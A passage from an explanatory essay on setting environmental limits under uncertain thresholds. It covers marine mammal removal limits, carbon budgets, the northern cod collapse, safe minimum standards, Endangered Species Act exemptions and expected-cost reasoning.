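Fishing nets drown dolphins and porpoises by accident, and few boats kill many. The US Marine Mammal Protection Act deals with this diffuse harm by limiting the total. Since 1994 it has required human-caused deaths in each population to stay below a number called the potential biological removal:

potential biological removal = minimum population estimate × half the maximum growth rate × recovery factor

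For a population with a minimum estimate of 1,000 animals, a maximum growth rate of 4% a year and a recovery factor of 0.5, the limit is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 10 deaths a year. In the simplest model of population growth, a population at half its natural maximum size grows at half its maximum rate, so these 1,000 animals would add about 20 a year. The limit allows deaths equal to half of that increase and leaves the rest for recovery. The recovery factor can range from 0.1 to 1. Taylor, Scott and colleagues (2003), in *Suggested Guidelines for Recovery Factors for Endangered Marine Mammals*, give 0.1 as the default for endangered species, which would reduce the limit to 2 deaths a year.

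The formula leaves open how cautious the minimum estimate should be. *Calculating limits to the allowable human-caused mortality of cetaceans and pinnipeds* (Wade, 1998) settled this by simulation. (Cetaceans are whales, dolphins and porpoises, and pinnipeds are seals, sea lions and walruses.) Each simulated population was surveyed imperfectly and lost as many animals as the formula allowed. A version of the rule passed if at least 95% of the populations met two criteria. A population that started at its most productive size had to be at or above that size after 20 years, and one that started at 30% of its natural maximum had to have recovered to its most productive size after 100 years.

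The rule passed when the minimum estimate was the 20th percentile of the survey's error distribution, which the true population has about an 80% chance of exceeding. Wade then ran trials in which the information was biased as well as imprecise, and the rule passed those too when the recovery factor was 0.5. This is partly because the formula multiplies its terms, so halving the result cancels out a twofold overestimate of either the population or its growth rate.

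More precise surveys raise the limit. Suppose two surveys both give a best estimate of 1,180 dolphins. If the first has a standard error of 20%, its 20th percentile is about 1,000 and the limit is 10 deaths. If the second has a standard error of 80%, its 20th percentile is about 650 and the limit falls to 6 or 7. A fishing industry that wants a higher limit therefore has a reason to pay for better surveys. By contrast, a chemical company whose limit depends on the highest dose without observed harm may get a higher limit from a small experiment.

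### Carbon budgets

Global warming rises almost in proportion to the total amount of carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted. Scientists can therefore convert a temperature target into a remaining carbon budget, the amount that people can still emit before reaching it. Forster (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, shows the calculation for 1.5°C:

1. Human activity had warmed the planet by an average of 1.24°C over 2016–2025, and pollutants other than carbon dioxide will add an estimated 0.10°C. That leaves 0.16°C.
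2. Each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide causes about 0.45°C of warming, so 0.16°C corresponds to about 360 billion tonnes, counted from the middle of the decade.
3. People had already emitted 213 billion tonnes by the end of 2025, and feedbacks such as thawing permafrost use up another 7 billion.

These rounded figures leave about 140 billion tonnes, and the published estimate is 130 billion. That budget gives a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C, and better odds require a smaller one. The budgets below are in billions of tonnes, counted from the start of 2026.

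| Chance of staying below the target | 1.5°C | 2°C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 130 | 1,050 |
| 67% | 80 | 860 |
| 83% | 30 | 690 |
| 90% | 10 | 600 |

Emissions in 2026 should total 43.3 billion tonnes, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026). At that rate, the budget for a 90% chance of staying below 1.5°C ran out in late March, and the budget for an 83% chance ran out in September. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, published on 10 November, gives the newest estimate of the remaining budget for 1.5°C: 150 billion tonnes, or less than four years of current emissions. This figure is higher than 130 billion tonnes, but it comes from a separate calculation, so the difference does not mean that the budget grew during the year.

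The percentages cover only the uncertainty about how strongly the temperature responds to carbon dioxide. Forster reports that success or failure in cutting other emissions, such as methane, could move the budget by around 200 billion tonnes in either direction, which is more than the whole central budget for 1.5°C. Including further uncertainties makes some of the budgets for low temperature targets and high odds of meeting them negative, which means the world would already be committed to passing the target unless people later removed carbon dioxide from the air.

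The uncertainty in a carbon budget also differs from the one facing the ten parties. Governments chose the 1.5°C limit in the Paris Agreement, and the uncertainty is about how much carbon dioxide it takes to get there. The temperature at which an ice sheet starts to collapse is a separate unknown, and could be 1.3°C or 2.5°C. A budget that gives a 67% chance of staying below 1.5°C could therefore give a higher or lower chance of avoiding a tipping point.

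### What the formulas depend on

Computing a margin requires a measurable quantity. Carbon dioxide emissions and dolphin deaths can both be measured, although observers miss some of the deaths. Harms that weaken animals without killing them are harder to measure. Williams, Thomas and colleagues, in *Gauging allowable harm limits to cumulative, sub-lethal effects of human activities*, studied such harms in two whale populations and warned that including every source of uncertainty can make the range of predictions very wide. A formula that uses the cautious end of such a range may return a limit close to zero, which is the same difficulty that planetary boundaries have with novel entities.

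Repeated assessment matters because the first estimate is usually wrong. The central carbon budget for 1.5°C has fallen by about 370 billion tonnes since the start of 2020. Emissions account for only about 250 billion of that, and most of the rest comes from better estimates of how much warming airborne particles had been offsetting. A government that fixed its share of the budget in 2020 and never revised it would have been using a figure that was far too high. Revisions can also raise the budget. People emitted about 42 billion tonnes in 2025, yet the estimate stayed at 130 billion tonnes. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) attributes this to a reassessment that found less additional human-caused warming than scientists had expected.

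Reassessing the limit adds risk if the tolerated chance starts afresh each time. If the ten parties stop at 105 and nothing happens, a new 5% tolerance applied to the range above 105 moves the limit to just under 110. After ten limits set in this way, the total is 140, and there is a 40% chance that they would have crossed the threshold along the way, even though they never accepted more than a 5% chance at a time. A tolerance for an irreversible loss therefore has to cover all the successive limits combined.

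Simulation can catch problems like this before they do damage. It tests the whole procedure, including the surveys, the formula, the renewals and the population's response, whereas a calculation of measurement error covers only one part. Fisheries scientists now do this routinely and call it management strategy evaluation. Among the formulas here, potential biological removal has the best support, because Wade specified in advance what counted as failure and looked for settings that avoided it. The toxicologists' factor of 100 has never had a comparable test. Martin and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether the resulting doses give the intended protection, since animal experiments cannot detect a risk as small as one in 100,000.

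### Northern cod and the errors nobody modelled

A margin computed from known error does not protect against errors left out of the calculation. The northern cod stock off Newfoundland and Labrador shows how large such errors can be. Fleets, most of them foreign, caught more than 800,000 tonnes from it in 1968. Canada gained control of most of the fishing grounds in 1977 and aimed to catch about a fifth of the fish each year, a rate its managers considered cautious.

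Fisheries scientists judged the size of the cod stock partly by how much trawlers caught per hour. As the cod declined, the remaining fish gathered in dense schools, and crews with improving equipment kept finding them, so catches per hour stayed high. Scientists later estimated that the share of fish killed each year had been at least double the target.

By 1989 scientists had recognised much of the problem and calculated that fishing at the target rate meant a catch of 125,000 tonnes. The government, worried about jobs in coastal towns, allowed 235,000. In July 1992 it closed the fishery and put some 30,000 people out of work. It expected the closure to last two years, but the commercial fishery did not reopen until 2024.

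Canada did not use the American buffer formula for northern cod, so the collapse is not a direct test of it, but the formula's effect can be calculated. A twofold overestimate of the stock has a probability of about 3% with a σ of 0.36, and about 8% with the later value of 0.5. With a 40% tolerance, the formula would have cut the catch by 9% or 12% respectively, when the catch needed to fall by half. Repeating the assessment each year helped little because every assessment used the misleading catch rates.

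The collapse had other causes besides bad measurement. The catch the government allowed in 1989 was almost twice what the target implied, and a buffer is useless if ministers can override it. Scientists also still disagree about how much of the collapse to blame on unusually cold water and a rise in natural deaths. If natural deaths did rise, that was another error the calculation left out, because the assessments assumed a constant natural death rate.

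Supporters of computed margins can reply that a good rule allows for bias as well as imprecision. Wade's trials included both, and a recovery factor of 0.5 would have offset a twofold overestimate like the one for cod. But a simulation covers only the biases that somebody thinks to include. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* offers a more general remedy, which is to treat doubt about an error distribution as a further source of uncertainty. Adding that doubt widens the distribution, so protecting the same share of cases requires a larger factor.

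The effect can be large. Suppose the ten parties think there is a 10% chance that their range is wrong and the threshold lies between 50 and 100, with every value equally likely. The chance of crossing at 105 is then 14.5% instead of 5%. To get back to 5%, they would have to stop at 75, well below what they had taken to be the lowest possible threshold. They can't measure the 10%, so they have to judge how far to trust their own model. But they can state that judgement as a separate number, so that anyone who disagrees can change it and recompute the limit.

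## The view that protection comes first unless the cost is intolerable: safe minimum standards

Planetary boundaries and computed buffers don't cover cases where keeping to the limit would be ruinous. If each of the ten parties needs 12 units to feed its people, equal shares of 100 units leave all of them short. Under a safe minimum standard, society keeps to a protective limit without asking each time whether the benefits exceed the costs, and abandons it only when the cost of keeping it becomes unacceptable.

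### The critical zone

The economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed the safe minimum standard in *Resource Conservation* (1952). He was concerned with renewable resources such as species, soils and groundwater, which can last indefinitely unless people run them down too far. Bishop and Scott quote his definition in *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*. A society meets the standard by staying out of a "critical zone", the conditions "which would make it uneconomical to halt or reverse depletion".

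The word "uneconomical" makes this line different from a tipping point in nature. A resource is economically lost once restoring it would cost more than people think it is worth, which happens before it is biologically lost and no amount of money could restore it. Seidl and Tisdell (2000), in *Neglected Features of the Safe Minimum Standard*, stress that economic loss depends on technology, on what people want and on their institutions. Lake Veluwe, when it was murky, might have counted as lost in a country that could not afford to clean it up or did not care about its stonewort.

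Seidl and Tisdell place the critical zone just above the point at which recovery becomes uneconomic. Suppose a fish stock reaches that point at about 500 tonnes, but managers are unsure of the figure and treat everything from 500 to 800 tonnes as dangerous. The standard is then 800 tonnes, the safe edge of the zone, much as a planetary boundary is set at the cautious end of the uncertainty range.

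Ciriacy-Wantrup did not think anyone could find the best level of protection by comparing costs and benefits, because nobody knew the odds of a loss or could measure its size. He expected a safe minimum standard to cost little compared with the losses it might prevent, since better farming methods or education could often protect a resource cheaply. He still wanted economists to look for the cheapest way to meet the standard.

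### Bishop's table

In 1978 the economist Richard Bishop gave the idea its usual form, that society should adopt the standard unless the social cost of doing so is unacceptably large. He treated the decision as a game against nature, in which society chooses before it learns the facts.

In a simplified example, a wild plant carries resistance to a crop disease that would do damage of 100. Nobody knows whether the disease will ever arrive. Protecting the plant means leaving its land undeveloped, at a cost of 20. The table shows society's loss in each case.

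| Choice | Disease never arrives | Disease arrives | Worst loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protect the plant | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Let it die out | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The minimax loss rule is to choose the option whose worst loss is smallest, which here means protecting the plant. The rule requires no probabilities. With these figures, it would favour protection at any cost below 100. In real cases nobody knows that figure, so Bishop relied on a judgement about whether the cost is acceptable.

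The rule also prevents small losses from adding up, which matters for diffuse harms. Alan Randall and Michael Farmer wrote in 1995 that it puts biodiversity beyond routine trade-offs, in which giving up 90 cents' worth of biodiversity for a dollar's worth of ground beef counts as a gain. A thousand such trades could each pass a cost-benefit test and together push a species into the critical zone.

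Some economists doubt that the losses are large enough to justify special treatment. David Simpson and Amy Craft estimated in 1996 that one more species is worth about $33,000 to drug research, and that losing a quarter of all species would cost that research $111 billion, or about 0.01% of projected world output. Bishop and Scott reply that the estimate leaves out farming, energy and the services that ecosystems provide, and that it assumes drugs are close substitutes for one another. They also object to its discount rate of 3% a year, at which a dollar of harm a century from now counts for 5 cents today. The estimate is useful evidence against the claim that every species could be worth a fortune to medicine, but much weaker evidence about what happens when an ecosystem fails.

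### Regret in the ten-party example

A related rule, minimax regret, is to choose the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between the result people get and the best result they could have got by knowing the facts. If the ten parties knew the threshold, they would do best to stop exactly there.

| Total units | Worst combined result | Threshold that causes most regret | Best result with that threshold | Greatest regret |
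| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | +100 | 200 | +200 | 100 |
| 150 | −350 | Just under 150 | Almost +150 | Almost 500 |
| 300 (no limit) | −200 | 200 | +200 | 400 |

A limit of 100 has a greatest regret of 100, because the parties might have had 200 and got only 100. Unrestricted use has a greatest regret of 400. A limit of 100 also has the best worst result, so it is the best choice under both rules. A limit of 150 does worse on both measures than no limit at all. If the threshold is below 150, the parties suffer the whole loss and have also given up half of their possible gains.

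These rules take the size of the loss into account, unlike the rule of stopping at the cautious end. With a loss of 5 per party, unrestricted use would cause no regret, whereas a limit of 100 could cause regret of up to 150. The recommendation switches at a loss of 20 per party.

Neither rule takes the odds into account. At a total of 101 the worst combined result is −399, and both rules reject that total whether the chance of crossing is one in a hundred or one in a million. This is a serious fault when people have good estimates of the odds, but it does no harm when they have none. Bishop and Scott argue that decisions about species are harder still, because people cannot even list all the possible outcomes, a condition they call "nescience". A table of losses is then incomplete, and they defend the standard as a sensible rule of thumb rather than as the solution to a game.

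### The same plant in a different game

In 1991 Richard Ready and Bishop found that the case for protection can reverse. They called the plant example above an insurance game, in which the disaster is uncertain and the remedy is certain. In their lottery game, the crop disease is sure to arrive, but nobody knows whether the plant carries resistance to it.

| Choice | Plant has no resistance | Plant has resistance | Worst loss |
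| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protect the plant | 120 | 20 | 120 |
| Let it die out | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Minimax loss now favours extinction. It would even if protection cost only 1, because the worst case would be a loss of 101 with protection and 100 without it. Yet in both games society is deciding whether to accept a small cost for a chance of avoiding a large loss.

In 1999 the economist Dennis Palmini answered that minimax loss was the wrong rule because it ignores regret, meaning how much is lost by choosing wrongly. Minimizing the greatest possible regret favors protecting the plant in both games. The greatest regret from protecting it is 20, the money wasted if the plant turns out to be unnecessary or useless. The greatest regret from letting it die out is 80, the damage of 100 minus the 20 saved.

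This repairs the inconsistency but makes protection harder to justify. If protection cost 60 in the insurance game, minimax loss would still favour it, but the regret criterion would favour extinction because protection could save only 40. Seidl and Tisdell add that the regret criterion still requires estimates of costs and benefits that nobody can make with confidence. They conclude that game theory cannot settle the matter and that a society has to decide how cautious to be. Their conclusion seems right about the general case, although Michael Margolis and Eric Nævdal have since identified conditions under which ordinary optimisation leads to a safe minimum standard.

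### What counts as intolerable

Bishop acknowledged that economics alone cannot determine when a cost is unacceptably large, so a government can call any cost intolerable when it wants to abandon the standard. The exception for intolerable costs may also matter more now than it did in the 1950s. Seidl and Tisdell point out that most conservation problems were local then, and most uses of resources probably met the standard already. Protection on a global scale may cost far more than Ciriacy-Wantrup expected.

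In 1998, Farmer and Randall asked what people with differing moral views could all accept. Someone who wants to maximise welfare and someone who believes in strict duties to future generations might both agree to give up cheap beef to save a species, but also that nobody should starve to save it. In 1995 they had compared three major schools of ethics and found that all supported considering a safe minimum standard. They wanted a "serious and searching decision process" before anyone relaxed the standard.

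Agreement of this kind is easiest in extreme cases, which leaves a wide range of cases in between unsettled. People also disagree about the facts and about how much risk to take, and Seidl and Tisdell warn that in practice somebody often imposes the final choice. A demanding procedure can still make exceptions harder to abuse, even if it cannot determine which exceptions are right.

Bishop and Scott make the standard more practical by treating it as a "soft constraint". Analysts first assume full protection and work out what it would cost, so that people can debate a definite figure. Bishop and Scott also compare the present generation to a trustee, whom American law expects to be more careful with other people's property than with their own. This comparison supports spending a good deal on protection but does not establish how much.

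The German economist Ulrich Hampicke asked who would find the cost intolerable. He argued that in many conservation conflicts in poor countries, a fairer distribution of wealth would make the cost bearable. Suppose two of the ten parties need 12 units each and the other eight need only 8. Equal shares of 10 would be intolerable for the two, but all ten together need only 88 units, so they can keep the limit of 100 if they divide it differently. If all ten need 12, they need 120 in total, and no division of the 100 will be enough. They would then have to accept a 20% chance of crossing the threshold or find outside help. Bishop's rule allows them to relax the limit but doesn't specify how far.

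### Finding the edge of the zone

Critics also object that the standard gives no method for finding where the critical zone begins. For a species, the obvious threshold to use is the smallest population likely to survive. Seidl and Tisdell report that in most cases nobody can determine this number, because each population would need its own study and the answer depends on genetics, chance and a changing environment. They add that several economists have ignored this difficulty and assumed that people can calculate the threshold and safely approach it.

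Ciriacy-Wantrup had anticipated this and preferred to define the standard through practices or conditions rather than a single quantity. For rivers, he suggested keeping enough dissolved oxygen in the water for fish to live. Similarly, communities that share a fishery or forest often restrict how, when and where people may harvest rather than how much.

Rules about practices, like a cap on each source, can still let the total grow with the number of sources. The oxygen standard avoids this because it applies to the river as a whole. But somebody still has to decide how much oxygen is enough, and harm may be close by the time oxygen runs low.

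Another response is to shift the burden of proof, so that those who want to add to the pressure must show that the addition is harmless. Opponents object that nobody can prove complete harmlessness. Seidl and Tisdell reply that a law can set the standard of proof separately, as courts do, and require less than certainty. Shifting the burden is useful because it decides who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, but it does not locate the zone.

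### The God Squad

The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 comes close to a safe minimum standard in law. It forbids federal agencies to carry out, fund or permit anything likely to jeopardise the survival of a listed species. In 1978 the Supreme Court applied this rule to the Tellico Dam in Tennessee, which was about 90% complete and threatened the only known population of the snail darter, a small fish. The court stopped the dam even though it accepted that doing so would waste many millions of dollars. Within five months Congress had created a committee of senior officials, soon nicknamed the God Squad, that could grant exemptions from the Act.

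The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Act (ESA)* describes how a committee grants exemptions, normally by five votes out of seven. The committee has to find that there is no reasonable alternative, that the project's benefits clearly outweigh those of any course of action that would conserve the species, and that the project is in the public interest and matters to a region or the nation. The applicant must not have made commitments that rule out alternatives, and must pay for measures to reduce the harm. The law does not define an intolerable cost, but it makes an exemption hard to get.

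| Project | Species at risk | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tellico Dam, Tennessee | Snail darter | Committee refused unanimously in 1979; Congress exempted the dam later that year |
| Grayrocks Dam, Wyoming | Whooping crane | Exempted in 1979, with limits on water use and a $7.5 million habitat fund |
| Oil refinery, Maine | Bald eagle, whales | Application of 1979 abandoned |
| Barge dock, Illinois | Orange-footed pearly mussel | Application of 1985 withdrawn |
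| Dredging, Florida | Manatee | Application of 1986 withdrawn |
| 44 timber sales, Oregon | Northern spotted owl | 13 exempted in 1992 by five votes to two; the agency later dropped the sales |
| Gulf of Mexico oil and gas | Rice's whale and others | Exempted unanimously in 2026 on national security grounds |

Before 2026 the committee granted few exemptions. It refused one for the Tellico project, which Cecil Andrus, its chair in 1979, called "ill-conceived and uneconomical", so protecting the fish meant giving up a project of doubtful value. Congress overrode the refusal through a spending bill. The fish disappeared from the flooded stretch, although biologists had found small populations in nine other places by 1984. At Grayrocks the committee approved a settlement that already protected the cranes. It rejected 31 of the Oregon timber sales, 11 of them because reasonable alternatives existed.

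The small number of applications suggests that protecting a species has rarely been an intolerable burden, since agencies usually find a way to modify a project. But some projects that would have passed the test may have been abandoned without an application, because applying can take 280 days, the applicant may have to pay for protective measures indefinitely, and few people want to argue publicly for an extinction.

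The committee granted the Gulf exemption under a different clause of the Act, which requires an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for national security. The Act does not define that phrase. According to the Congressional Research Service's *ESA "God Squad" Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* (2026), nobody had used this clause before. Greene (2026) reported in *Time* that the Gulf exemption was only the third in the committee's history.

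In May 2025 the National Marine Fisheries Service concluded that the Gulf's oil and gas programme was likely to jeopardise Rice's whale, because ships might hit the animals. The harm is diffuse, since any one voyage is unlikely to kill a whale. The agency also identified developing technology to avoid collisions as an alternative. Under the ordinary tests, a reasonable alternative rules out an exemption.

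In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth found that lawsuits over the agency's opinion threatened national security because a court might cancel the opinion and halt production. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf* reports that he acknowledged no halt was taking place. The Endangered Species Committee concluded that the ordinary tests did not apply and that it had no discretion to refuse the exemption. It met and voted within 15 minutes, according to *An Endangered Species Act Exemption Reveals Distrust of Process, Congress, and Courts* on the law blog Notice & Comment. The environmental law group Earthjustice argued in a court complaint that Gulf production was at record levels with the protections in place.

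A possible shutdown is a real cost, even before it happens. But nobody had to show that it was likely, that it would be intolerable or that a narrower remedy would fail, so the case is poor evidence of what protecting the whale would have cost. It does strongly suggest that a demanding test offers little protection if officials can invoke an undefined exception instead.

The exemption also cut short efforts to learn how large the danger was. A judge in Louisiana had ordered the fisheries agency to redo its study after the state and industry groups complained that the study overestimated the risks, but he withdrew the order because of the exemption (Bloomberg Law, *Judge Drops Order to Redo Whale Study After ‘God Squad’ Action*, 2026). Another judge then dismissed a separate challenge to the study as moot (Farah, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis after ‘God Squad’*, 2026).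 The government has meanwhile argued that only appeals courts may review the exemption (Bloomberg Law, *‘God Squad’ Species Case Filed in the Wrong Court, DOJ Argues*, 2026). In November, WORLD's *Court kills fourth lawsuit challenging Gulf oil drilling* (2026) reported another defeat for opponents of Gulf drilling. The committee's order keeps the existing measures against ship strikes, but the Harvard programme finds it unclear how anyone could enforce them under the Act.

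### The wider precautionary principle

The precautionary principle applies similar caution to threats of every kind, including chemicals, new technologies and climate change. Under the modest version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Stronger versions require governments to act against such threats, or to forbid an activity until its supporters show that it is safe.

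A strong version can look absurd. If people always chose the option with the best worst outcome, a rule known as maximin, they would never board a plane for a better job in another city, since the plane might crash. The economist John Harsanyi made this objection to maximin in 1975. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied by limiting where the rule applies. Building on John Rawls, he argued that maximin is reasonable when four conditions hold:

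- People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that they can hardly accept.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The plane example fails the test, because people know that crashes are rare and care a great deal about a better job. The original numbers don't settle whether the ten parties pass. The first condition holds if they know only that the threshold lies between 100 and 200. If they also know that every value in that range is equally likely, the condition fails, and Gardiner's argument gives them no reason to ignore the odds. A limit of 100 guarantees each party 10, and the most each could safely have is 20. The second condition holds if 10 is enough to live on and the rest is luxury, but fails if they need 12. In this respect, the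 second condition has much the same effect as Bishop's exception for intolerable costs.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a different problem in *Laws of Fear* (2005), which is that precautions carry risks too. Banning a pesticide may let malaria spread, and slow approval of new drugs may leave patients without treatment. A principle that forbids every serious risk therefore forbids both an activity and the ban on it. In Sunstein's view, people think such a principle guides them only because they notice some dangers and overlook others.

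Suppose that holding the ten parties to 10 units each might cause a famine in which each loses 60. The worst result of the limit is then −50 each, compared with −20 for unrestricted use, so maximin recommends no limit. Gardiner could answer that his conditions no longer hold, because the cautious option doesn't guarantee an acceptable minimum. The principle would then not apply, so it wouldn't recommend the wrong choice, but it also wouldn't help the parties choose. Sunstein still accepts a narrower precautionary principle against catastrophe, for cases in which the worst outcomes are terrible and nobody can assign probabilities to them.

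The philosopher Daniel Steel tried to answer the charge with proportionality in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). His first requirement is consistency, meaning that the standard of evidence and harm that justifies a precaution must not also count against it. His second is efficiency, which means choosing the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

Suppose the parties decide to guard against any loss of 50 or more each that has a plausible cause. The loss from crossing the threshold qualifies. If the loss from the famine does too, a limit of 100 with equal shares fails the consistency test. A limit of 100 with a shared food reserve might pass, and if two such plans pass, the parties should choose the cheaper one. A famine does not count against the limit if nobody can explain how it would happen.

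This is a good answer to the claim that precaution must forbid everything, and it explains why a regulator can act on one uncertain danger without acting on every danger anyone can describe. But the parties still have to agree on how much evidence makes a cause plausible. If they require very little, every precaution may fail the consistency test, and if they require a great deal, they may ignore the threshold until they have crossed it.

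## The view that the limit should balance expected costs

A safe minimum standard gives way when its cost becomes intolerable, but economics alone cannot determine when that is. Many economists would drop the special treatment and weigh the cost of a limit against the danger it removes. On this view, an unknown threshold is simply a hazard. One more unit of the activity brings a gain and raises the chance of crossing, and the total should rise until the two balance:

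gain from one more unit = added chance of crossing × loss from crossing

The calculation treats the ten parties as if a single planner chose for all of them. Unlike minimax rules, it also requires probabilities.

### One more unit

With the original numbers, each unit gains 1. Above 100, each unit also adds one percentage point to the chance of losing 500, an expected loss of 5, so the parties should stop at 100. This is also the cautious end of the range, but on this view the limit could change if the gains or losses were different.

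Suppose crossing the threshold caused a total loss of only 150. Each unit between 100 and 200 would add an expected loss of 1.5 and a gain of 1. Yet the parties would end up with 150 if they went on to a total of 300, compared with 100 if they stopped at 100. This is because they have certainly crossed the threshold by 200, so every unit after that is pure gain. With constant gains, the choice is therefore between stopping at 100 and ignoring the threshold, and stopping is better only if crossing causes a loss of more than 200. By the same arithmetic, a town could be better off letting its lake turn murky if keeping phosphorus out cost more than the clear water was worth.

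The gain from each extra unit usually falls as the total grows, because people tend to use the first units for whatever matters most to them. Suppose the next unit is worth 10 − S/25 when the total is S. It is worth 10 at the start, 6 at a total of 100 and nothing at 250. The expected loss from an extra unit in the danger range is still 5, so the best limit is 125, where the gain has fallen to 5.

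| Limit | Combined gain | Chance of crossing | Expected loss | Expected net result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 800 | 0% | 0 | 800 |
| 125 | 937.5 | 25% | 125 | 812.5 |
| 250 (threshold ignored) | 1,250 | 100% | 500 | 750 |

The best limit beats the cautious one by only 12.5, and the parties must accept a one-in-four chance of losing 500 to get that gain. Parties who dislike risk even slightly would prefer a limit of 100. Economists can allow for this by counting a large loss as greater than its actual amount. If the parties treat the loss of 500 as if it were 600, the formula gives a limit of 100.

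Ignorance about the threshold also affects the calculation in an unexpected way. The ranges below all have a midpoint of 150, and the gains and the loss stay the same.

| Threshold equally likely anywhere in | Chance added by each unit in the range | Best limit | Chance of crossing at that limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 140–160 | 5 points | 140 | 0% |
| 100–200 | 1 point | 125 | 25% |
| 50–250 | 0.5 points | 187.5 | 69% |

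When the range widens from 100–200 to 50–250, the expected-cost limit rises by half, whereas a computed buffer with a tolerated risk of 5% would fall from 105 to 60. The expected-cost limit rises because a wider range spreads the same probability over more possible thresholds, so lowering the limit by one unit reduces the risk by less. This reasoning is sound if the probabilities are real. It is much less attractive if the range is wide because nobody has done the research, since a scientist who admits to knowing less would then be arguing for a looser limit.

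### What a safe step teaches

In the case considered so far, the parties choose their total once and cannot revise it. Suppose instead that they raise it one unit at a time and know immediately if they cross the threshold. Each safe step then rules out part of the range where the threshold could lie, so at a total of 140, for example, the next unit has a 1 in 60 chance of crossing it.

Seeing a crossing at once also lets the parties recover part of the loss. Since the loss has already happened, they may as well go on to 250, where the gains run out. Going on from 140 would bring in another 242, reducing the net loss from a crossing there from 500 to 258. A 1 in 60 chance of losing 258 is an expected loss of about 4.3, and the next unit gains about 4.4. The best plan is therefore to stop at about 140 if no crossing has happened by then. Its expected result is about 905, nearly 100 better than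 choosing 125 in advance, although the chance of a crossing along the way is 40%.

Once the parties have stopped at 140, they learn nothing more. The next unit is as dangerous a year later as it was on the day they stopped, so they have no reason to resume. In this respect the expected-cost approach does better than a rule that sets the limit at the cautious end of whatever range remains, or one that allows a new 5% risk after each quiet period, because both of those rules keep raising the limit.

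In 1976 the economist Murray Kemp studied a simple version of this problem, in which someone eats a cake of unknown size and learns how big it was only when it runs out. Kumar (2005), in *How to eat a cake of unknown size*, recounts Kemp's finding that the eater need not cut down steadily over time, as an impatient person would with a cake of known size. The best plan depends on the hazard, the chance that the cake ends with the next bite, given that it has lasted so far.

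Suppose the eater's satisfaction each year is the square root of the amount eaten, and satisfaction a year from now counts for about 2% less than satisfaction today. If the cake is known to weigh 100 kilograms, the best plan is to start at 4 kilograms a year and eat about 4% less each year. Now suppose the cake weighs 100 kilograms on average, but each bite is equally likely to be the last, however much has been eaten. Because that chance never changes, the best plan is to eat a steady 2 kilograms a year until the cake runs out.

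The ten parties face a rising hazard. The next unit has a 1 in 100 chance of crossing the threshold at a total of 100, 1 in 50 at 150 and 1 in 10 at 190. Learning that 150 is safe makes it more likely that the threshold is at 151. Other beliefs can produce a falling hazard, in which case Kumar finds that consumption should eventually speed up. Having come this far safely can therefore support either caution or boldness, depending on what people believed about the threshold at the outset.

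History can matter even more. Suppose the parties never made a plan and have drifted to 160 without crossing the threshold. Going higher is too dangerous. Going back to 140 would give up gains without adding safety, because everything up to 160 has turned out to be safe. The best course is to stay at 160, and the same would be true at 150 or 180. Tsur and Zemel (1996), in *Accounting for global warming risks*, found the same pattern for greenhouse gases. When the danger lies in not knowing the trigger level, there is an interval of pollution levels within which emissions should match what nature removes. Below the interval, pollution should rise to its lower end, and above it, pollution should fall to its upper end. If the planner ignored the danger, there would be a single best level.

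Tsur and Zemel returned to this result in their 2012 survey, *Dynamic and stochastic analysis of environmental and natural resources*. They point out that learning gives the planner no reason to revise the original plan, because that plan already specifies what to do until the threshold is crossed.

Applied to the climate, this reasoning conflicts sharply with the planetary boundaries framework, which sets the limit for carbon dioxide at 350 parts per million. If crossing the threshold caused immediate damage, reaching 426 parts per million without that damage would show that the threshold is higher. Avoiding the threshold would then be no reason to return to 350, though other damage from warming might be.

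Economists have also put such thresholds into detailed models of the climate and the economy. They usually state the best policy as a carbon tax, a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide equal to the expected harm from that tonne. (In the ten-party example with a limit of 125, the matching charge is 5 per unit.) Lemoine and Traeger (2014), in *Watch Your Step*, modelled a policymaker who doesn't know where a climate threshold lies and learns about it by watching how the climate responds in each period. Crossing the threshold changes how the climate behaves from then on, so the loss is whatever harm remains after the policymaker adjusts, rather than a fixed fine. The possibility of crossing raised the best carbon tax, by more as time went on, and lowered peak warming under the best policy by up to 0.5°C.

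The effect was larger when the model contained several thresholds. *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2016) included three tipping points, each of which could make the others more or less likely. Accounting for all three nearly doubled the best carbon tax and cut peak warming under the best policy by about 1°C. These figures depend on assumptions about how bad each shift would be, so they too are subject to impact uncertainty. But they show that balancing expected costs need not lead to complacency about thresholds.

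### When the damage comes late

All of this learning depends on a crossing becoming apparent soon after it happens, which it would not with ice sheets. *Inertia Risk* (Crépin and Nævdal, 2020) models one source of delay. In its model, high temperatures act indirectly, by building up stress in the environment that may trigger a catastrophe, possibly long after temperatures have stopped rising.

Suppose that in the ten-party example every unit above 100 adds one point of lasting stress a year, and the unknown threshold is a level of stress. A total held at 125 adds 25 points every year, so four years at 125 add as much stress as one year at 200. Because the danger grows even while the total stays constant, a limit on the total has to come with a limit on how long the parties may stay at that level. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Adding realism to risks* (2019), a summary of the work, notes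 that the delay also gives managers who understand the build-up more time to react, and that they may still avert the catastrophe.

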